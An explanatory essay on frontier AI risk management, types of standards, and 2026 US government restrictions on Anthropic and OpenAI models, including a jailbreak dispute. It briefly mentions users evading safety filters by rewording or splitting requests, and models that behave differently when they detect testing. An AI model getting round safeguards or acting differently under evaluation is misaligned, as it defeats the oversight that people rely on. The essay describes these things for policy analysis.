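# Risk management and safeguard standards for frontier AI development

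## What frontier AI, risk management and standards are

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its day. Frontier models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and few companies can afford to build them. Governments worried about what these models could do have roughly two options. They can respond to problems as they arise, by ordering a company to change, restrict or withdraw a model, or they can decide in advance how every developer must assess the danger, which protections a given danger requires, and who checks that the protections work. Standards are the documents that set out these requirements. Makers of medical devices and aircraft have worked under standards for decades, but those for frontier AI are new, incomplete and still largely voluntary.

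### Frontier AI and its severe risks

The usual definition of frontier AI comes from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which used the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" excludes narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Because the most advanced models change, a rule for frontier AI covers different models each year. The definition also sets no test score or amount of computing power for deciding borderline cases.

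The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a government summit in 2023, uses "model" for the trained program and "system" for the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, content filters and tools. The distinction matters because many protections are part of the system, so anyone who obtains the model alone gets it without those protections.

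Standards work concentrates on four severe risks. A model could give an untrained person the knowledge and laboratory guidance to make a biological or chemical weapon. It could find weak points in software and write the code for a cyberattack. Loss of control means that nobody can direct or stop AI systems, and there is no clear way to regain control. Automated AI research means that AI takes over the work of improving AI, so its abilities could grow faster than people can test them.

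The evidence behind these four is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in real cyber operations by the end of 2025. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. Automated AI research appears in six of the twelve company policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same policies cover unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent much less, although the harm from such images is well documented. The usual list reflects a judgement about which harms could be catastrophic rather than a ranking of the harms AI has done so far.

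### Risk, safeguard and residual risk

Engineers gave these words exact meanings long before anyone applied them to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, is a good source for those meanings. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, the two worldwide federations of national standards bodies.

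A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the steam under pressure in a boiler in a laundry's basement. The harm would be scalded or dead workers and a wrecked building. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC scheme, probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the harm when it does. Moving the laundry's ironing tables upstairs therefore lowers the risk without changing the boiler. Similarly, tighter control over the sale of laboratory reagents lowers the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack without changing the model.

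The word "combines" is deliberately loose. Suppose one fault in the boiler would kill one worker every ten years on average, and another would kill ten workers at once every hundred years. The average toll is the same, but whether the two risks are equally bad is a question about values. Multiplying probability by severity answers it only for people who already think that only averages matter. This matters a lot for frontier AI, where the harms that worry people most are rare and very large.

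A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. The laundry has a technical safeguard, a safety valve that opens when the boiler's pressure passes a set point, and an organisational one, a rule that the owner must have an inspector examine the boiler every year. Each can partly make up for failures in the other. For example, the inspector may find that the valve has rusted shut.

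The risk that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk. The valve can jam the week after an inspection, the inspector can miss a crack, or the owner can wedge the valve closed to get more steam on a busy day. No further safeguard will bring the residual risk to zero, so at some point a person with authority has to decide how much of it to accept. That amount is the risk tolerance. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, a safe boiler is one whose residual risk somebody has judged acceptable, and it may still burst. The guide advises against using the word "safe" where it adds no information. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example, because buyers tend to hear a promise that nothing can go wrong.

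Risk management is a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating, reducing and monitoring risks. A laundry owner who reads an inspector's findings, replaces a valve and books the next visit does this on a small scale.

The vocabulary of risk management applies fairly easily to AI. If a model has expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens, a filter that blocks certain answers is a technical safeguard, and a procedure for vetting researchers before they get fuller access is an organisational one. The residual risk includes users getting past the filter by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues found that these methods still worked some of the time.

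The comparison with a boiler works less well when it comes to measuring risk. The ISO/IEC guide requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. A laundry boiler has one job, and its maker can list most of the ways people will misuse it, but the list for a frontier model has no obvious end. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build on top of it. A boiler also behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected, while AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they do.

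The word "risk" is ambiguous, which causes trouble in documents about AI. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. A developer that follows this definition literally could list a rival's earlier launch as a risk alongside a biological attack. Ziosi and colleagues borrow the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but take their idea of risk from the ISO/IEC guide, where it always concerns harm. That seems the right choice for frontier AI, since most of the people who would be harmed have no share in the developer's objectives.

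### What a standard is

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, formally defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The document must also be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A policy that one company writes for itself meets neither requirement.

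US federal practice defines standards more loosely. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on using standards (OMB, 2016), counts rules, test methods, definitions of terms and management practices as standards, whether or not they were agreed by consensus. It excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. A voluntary consensus standard is a narrower category that must come from an open process that no single interest dominates, with fair handling of objections and a route of appeal. Consensus here means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", so one company's objection can delay a standard but cannot block it.

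People who write about AI policy use the word "standard" even more loosely, for any documented and reusable set of requirements or methods for judging conduct or a product. This loose sense is the useful one for frontier AI because few of the documents that matter would meet the formal definition.

Standards also differ in what they regulate. A design standard, which OMB calls "prescriptive", specifies how to build something. For the boiler, it might set the grade and thickness of the steel and the width of the valve. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method open. It might require the boiler to hold one and a half times its working pressure without leaking. A process standard specifies what the organisation has to do. It might require the owner to list the ways the boiler could fail, decide how often to inspect for each, put a named person in charge and keep records.

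The committee that writes a design standard has usually assessed the risks already, so the manufacturer only has to comply, whereas a process standard requires the manufacturer to assess them. Under the ISO/IEC guide, drafters must choose openly whether the committee will assess the known hazards of a specific product or the standard's users will assess the hazards they identify themselves. The guide's examples of the second approach include ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

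For a frontier model, a design standard might require a particular filter on every answer about virology. A performance standard might require that a skilled team fail to extract instructions for a weapon within a fixed number of hours. A process standard might require a written risk assessment before release, signed by a senior officer who can refuse to sign.

Each type has a drawback. Design standards are easy to check, but they tie developers to the engineering that the committee knew about, and AI engineering quickly goes out of date. OMB tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible because they leave room for better methods. But performance standards need tests that people can trust, and laboratory results don't yet reliably predict what a frontier model will do in use. Process standards are appealing for general-purpose AI largely because they suit products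 whose uses nobody can list in advance, but a company can complete every step and still release something dangerous. Many real standards mix the types, and a sensible one for frontier AI would probably combine a process for finding the dangers with performance tests wherever good ones exist.

Existing formal standards on AI risk focus heavily on process. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, both date from 2023. Ziosi and colleagues note that they mainly address narrow AI.

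### Five kinds of document that people call standards

Standards bodies use "normative document" as the generic term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, as in the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN) glossary *Concepts, terms, definitions*. The term has not caught on in AI policy, where a minister, an engineer and a company lawyer may all say "standard" but mean different documents.

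| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | What happens if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The developer, for its own strongest models | That developer, because it promised to, or because a law adds a duty | Criticism and lost trust; legal consequences only where a law reaches the framework |
| Government guidance | A ministry or agency | Nobody | Nothing directly, though officials may turn the guidance into law later |
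| Consensus standard | Members of a recognised standards body, who draft it and vote on it | Nobody, until a law, contract or customer demands it | Loss of a certificate or a sale; a breach, if a law or contract requires the standard |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Independent experts, in a process that the European Commission organises | Nobody has to sign; companies that sign undertake to follow it | The company must show in another way that it meets the Act |
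| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody; the law behind it is what binds | The company loses the presumption that it complies with the law, and has to prove that it does |

Almost none of these documents are binding on their own. They become binding through a statute, a contract or a public promise, so a legislature can turn advice into an obligation by referring to it in a law, without any change to the text. For example, California's law SB 53 sets transparency requirements for company safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents.

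Company safety frameworks are the most detailed of the five on frontier risks, and the easiest to change. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. The developer chooses the thresholds and can revise them, and by the end of 2025 Google was on version 3.0 of its framework. Companies also use different scales. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", Nvidia scores models from one to five, and the Emirati company G42 has four levels. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether Nvidia's four is worse than OpenAI's "High". A consensus standard could set a common scale, but it would need agreement from companies that have each built internal procedures around their own.

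Signing the code of practice is optional, but the Act's obligations apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign, so the code is mostly a known way to comply. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

### How the idea entered AI policy

The UK government's paper of 27 October 2023 already contains much of the vocabulary used in later work. It was published days before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, for which the government had also asked the leading companies to publish their own safety policies. The paper described nine processes, from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting them against theft, and presented them as a potential menu for a very small number of companies, not as requirements. Its central idea was "responsible capability scaling", in which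 a developer decides before building a model what level of risk would be too much, commits in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold, and then assesses the residual risk once the safeguards are in place. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer should be prepared to pause. The paper called for thresholds concrete enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also expressed doubt that the science of testing could yet provide a reliable set of observations for judging this, and advised developers to set lower warning thresholds so as not to overshoot the ones that mattered. Seven months later, at the next summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this kind, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one.

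## What an ad hoc restriction is, and the June 2026 model shutdown

An ad hoc restriction is a limit that a government places on a particular model or company without first setting the criteria, tests and remedies. Suppose a town official closes a laundry because a competitor reported that its boiler looks dangerous. The boiler may be dangerous, but there is no published rule on which defects justify closure and no agreed inspection to determine whether this boiler has one. The official has shut the whole business when a new valve might have been enough, and the owner has nowhere to appeal.

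The padlocking lacks a published criterion, an agreed test, a remedy fitted to the problem and a route of appeal. A restriction can lack only some of these, so "ad hoc" is a matter of degree. An official who imposes an ad hoc restriction may still be right about the danger.

Licensing requires official permission before anyone may release a model or carry on some other activity. It can be slow and strict without being ad hoc, as long as applicants know what they have to show and the same rule covers everyone in their position. An emergency power lets officials act first and hear objections later. If the power has set conditions, the law specifies in advance who may use it, what they must find and how the target can challenge them. A standard can supply the criterion and the test that officials apply in licensing decisions or emergency orders.

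### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release.

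Security researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

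At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them.

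Two days later, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. On 16 June Bloomberg published the government's original letter, which the government had not made public. A customer sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

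### The dispute over the danger

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's side, which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the order as a reluctant last resort and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

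Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them, but said the flaws were minor and already known. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer that way.

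Anthropic is not a neutral source, and Rasser noted in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. But the two sides were partly addressing different questions, so both could be right. Sacks was concerned with whether the safeguards had held, and Anthropic with whether their failure gave an attacker anything that other public models didn't already offer. A published criterion would have settled which question mattered. If it had been Anthropic's, independent testers could have given rival models the same tasks and compared the results. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

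Even the order's trigger is disputed. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued an older quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Outsiders can't rule these out when officials don't publish their reasons.

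The order is better described as an ad hoc restriction than as a licensing regime, because it required a licence from only one company and nobody had published what an applicant would have to show. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complained that the order involved even less process than the voluntary arrangement the president had just announced. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) took a different view in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, arguing that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it.

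### How access came back

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

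Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Semafor quotes in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases". The public record doesn't make clear which promises the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered, so another developer can't learn from the episode what it would have to do to keep its own model online.

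The repair was much narrower than the shutdown. Anthropic updated one classifier to block one technique, whereas the order had removed two models from all users worldwide, including the security teams that were using Mythos 5 to protect software. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness, the government needed some way to make it do so. An order to fix it by a deadline would have been more narrowly targeted, but it isn't clear that Commerce had the legal power to issue one.

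### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS had used such letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's sales to China, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

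The first legal difficulty is identifying the controlled item. Export regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the letter doesn't identify any such item. The best candidate for controlled technology is the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers it runs on. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. As Rozenshtein observes, a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

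It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question and reads the answer sees neither the model's weights nor its source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, a change that would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

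Commerce could reply that access to a model might amount to a slow release of its technology, an argument that the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out. A rival can send the model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good, though distillation may well be easier than reconstructing source code.

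Rozenshtein also raises the theory that individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. This theory avoids the question of release, since users receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not specific categories of answers.

The order's breadth is also a problem. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns the risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for that concern, but the order covered every foreign person, which the firm calls unprecedented. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it does not settle whether access to a model is an export.

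Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay found the basis novel and uncertain, and its assessment deserves more weight because it drew on the letter's wording.

The customer lawsuit could have tested these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in July 2026. The court therefore never ruled on whether using a model is an export,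 and the case would not stop Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners so that they could test its security before a wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

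OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. If only legal commands count as restrictions, this wasn't one. But HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary any such review could be after what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI hadn't expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the company said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

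The request had most of the faults of the June order. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework, and the government had named no threshold of its own. No one had announced a test that would end the preview, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. But the remedy fit the concern much better. Customers did not lose a tool they already relied on, and a small group could use the model while testing continued. It seems fair to call this a mild ad hoc restriction, imposed through a request that OpenAI would have found hard to refuse.

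### The Pentagon's supply chain label

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in March 2026 is a harder case, because the law behind it did contain criteria. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

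The statute Hegseth cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is an emergency power with set conditions. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and notify Congress. He must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

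A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, compared these conditions with what officials had done. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote three days after the public announcements. The main risk it described was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The day after the designation, the memorandum's author was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully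 retaliated against a critic and denied the company a hearing. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. The ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

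Some parts of the label were therefore more clearly ad hoc than others. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal basis and was plainly ad hoc. The § 3252 designation was ad hoc in practice, because officials had criteria and did not follow them. The § 4713 designation is harder to call ad hoc, because a court has checked it against the statute and upheld it, though it may still be unwise. Anthropic could also base its arguments on the written conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a judge had already blocked the wider federal ban by early April.

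### The argument from urgency

The government's best defence is that some dangers require action before a standard can be written. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon had not used a less intrusive measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The argument is stronger for the June shutdown, because a working jailbreak could spread online within hours, while rulemaking takes months and standards often take years. Publishing the evidence might help attackers repeat the technique. Congress had also not created a power designed for dangerous AI models, so officials had to use existing laws.

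Courts accept some arguments of this kind. For example, the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before hearing its side, because a warning would give the group time to move the money. But officials must show why the particular case is urgent. Otherwise, Lin explained, they must notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. She found no such urgency in the Pentagon's case, partly because the Pentagon itself decides when a new Claude model enters its systems. Hegseth had also allowed up to six months for the changeover, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat of sabotage.

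Urgency could justify issuing the June order before a hearing. It doesn't justify the lack of criteria, because a legislature can write criteria before any emergency, as Congress did in § 3252. It also doesn't explain why the order had no end date.

But Lutnick could not create a new statute that Friday afternoon. A blunt order may have been better than doing nothing if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to repair a serious weakness. But if weaker public models offered the same help, as Anthropic says, the shutdown took a useful tool away from defenders and barely hindered attackers. An independent test could have settled much of this dispute, but the government and developers had not agreed on what it should measure.

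## The case for standards and the objections to it

The June shutdown convinced many people in AI policy that the United States needed standards, though they had different standards in mind. The argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models pose risks serious enough to need some limit.
2. A limit works better if developers can know it beforehand.
3. People can write down the criteria and tests that the limit needs.
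4. Developers will follow these standards, or someone can make them.
5. Therefore standards should replace case-by-case orders.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. Even a good standard can miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and officials would then need some way to act without a standard that covers it. If the premises are true, they support making standards the normal route and keeping orders for emergencies. They don't settle who should write the standards or whether anyone should be able to stop a release, and supporters disagree a lot about both.

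### Do frontier models need a limit?

Outright denial of the danger has become rarer. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, recalls in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that a draft executive order had called AI's catastrophic potential a "purely speculative suspicion" seven months earlier. By June the same administration was restricting models.

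A more serious objection comes from people who accept the danger but doubt that domestic limits would reduce it. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. Governments also have military reasons to cheat on any agreement, and voters who get better medicine from AI won't tolerate restraint for long. A country that slows only its own companies would therefore let others take the lead. A company that disliked its regulators could also move abroad or publish its model for anyone to copy.

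Koonin overstates how easily anyone can develop AI. A bedroom may serve as a laboratory for small models, as he suggests, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. A law can reach that few firms, but Ball expects that an ability which takes enormous computing power today will take much less within six to eighteen months, so a limit on frontier models mostly delays the spread of such abilities.

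Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan care most about how society uses that time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society is harder to attack and suffers less damage from attacks, for example because its software is up to date or because companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. These defences work against a model from any country, including one whose developer follows no standard.

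Resilience measures compete strongly with standards for money and political attention, but they are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) points out that stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to build. If dangerous abilities become cheap within eighteen months, many of these defences will arrive late, so any extra months that safeguards on frontier models can provide will be useful. Koonin himself would require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body that could demand fixes. That is a process standard, although he presents it as an alternative to approval before release.

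### Is it better to know the rule beforehand?

After the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. He expected them to keep refusing, because officials without criteria for approval cannot safely approve anything. Delay is expensive because a company earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. It also slows safety work, because developers learn from widespread use which safeguards are too strict or too weak.

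These benefits go mainly to developers, but the public gains too. A company that knows the requirement can build the safeguard before release. Outsiders can check whether the government treats a company it dislikes the same as one it favours, which was impossible in June.

The drawback of publishing a limit is that companies can see how to avoid it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule triggered by the computing power used in training gives developers a reason to stay just below the threshold. Regulators can partly solve this problem by publishing the criterion but keeping the test questions secret. They can't keep the threshold itself secret, because companies have to know whether the law applies to them.

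Too much secrecy would remove the benefit of a standard, because developers who can't read it would be hardly better off than they were on 12 June. The executive order of June 2026 relied on a classified testing programme, and Ball feared that the resulting standard might be classified too. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, while OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do it.

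### Can anyone write the criteria down?

This is the weakest premise, and one of the best arguments against it comes from a supporter of regulation. In a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws on the company's experience with its own safety framework. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little are likely to consume "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. For this reason, Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing.

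California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, illustrates the problem with using training compute to decide which models to regulate. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable and more dangerous. At about the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by doing more computing after the user had asked a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also list questions about what to count, such as whether a regulator should count repeated work twice when a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point.

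The danger can be harder to define than the size of the model. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposals line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and found that there is no accepted way to measure two of the main risks, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Even a familiar term can take years to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

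Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law could apply to any firm that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever its engineers build. Anthropic proposes combining the two approaches, so that the rules cover a developer if it builds models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These criteria determine who has to comply, but not what level of safety is enough. For that, Ball suggests starting from the frameworks that companies have already written and improving them with experience. He thought that a government standard issued in June might be irrelevant by September.

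Legislators have had more success with duties that don't depend on a pass mark. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found four measures for frontier developers that recurred in American and foreign legislation. The strictest US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators can evidently define a duty to publish a framework or report an incident. They can also require developers to test for loss of control, but nobody has yet invented a good test.

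### Will developers follow the standards?

Frontier AI is too young to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from older industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical makers' trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required every member company to promise to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. But in the early years no outsiders checked whether companies followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for those that didn't.

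In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promise made a difference. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the norm for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that didn't. The industry got cleaner during these years, but members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly.

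Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001 on about 3,300 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They found a worse result for the programme, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside it.

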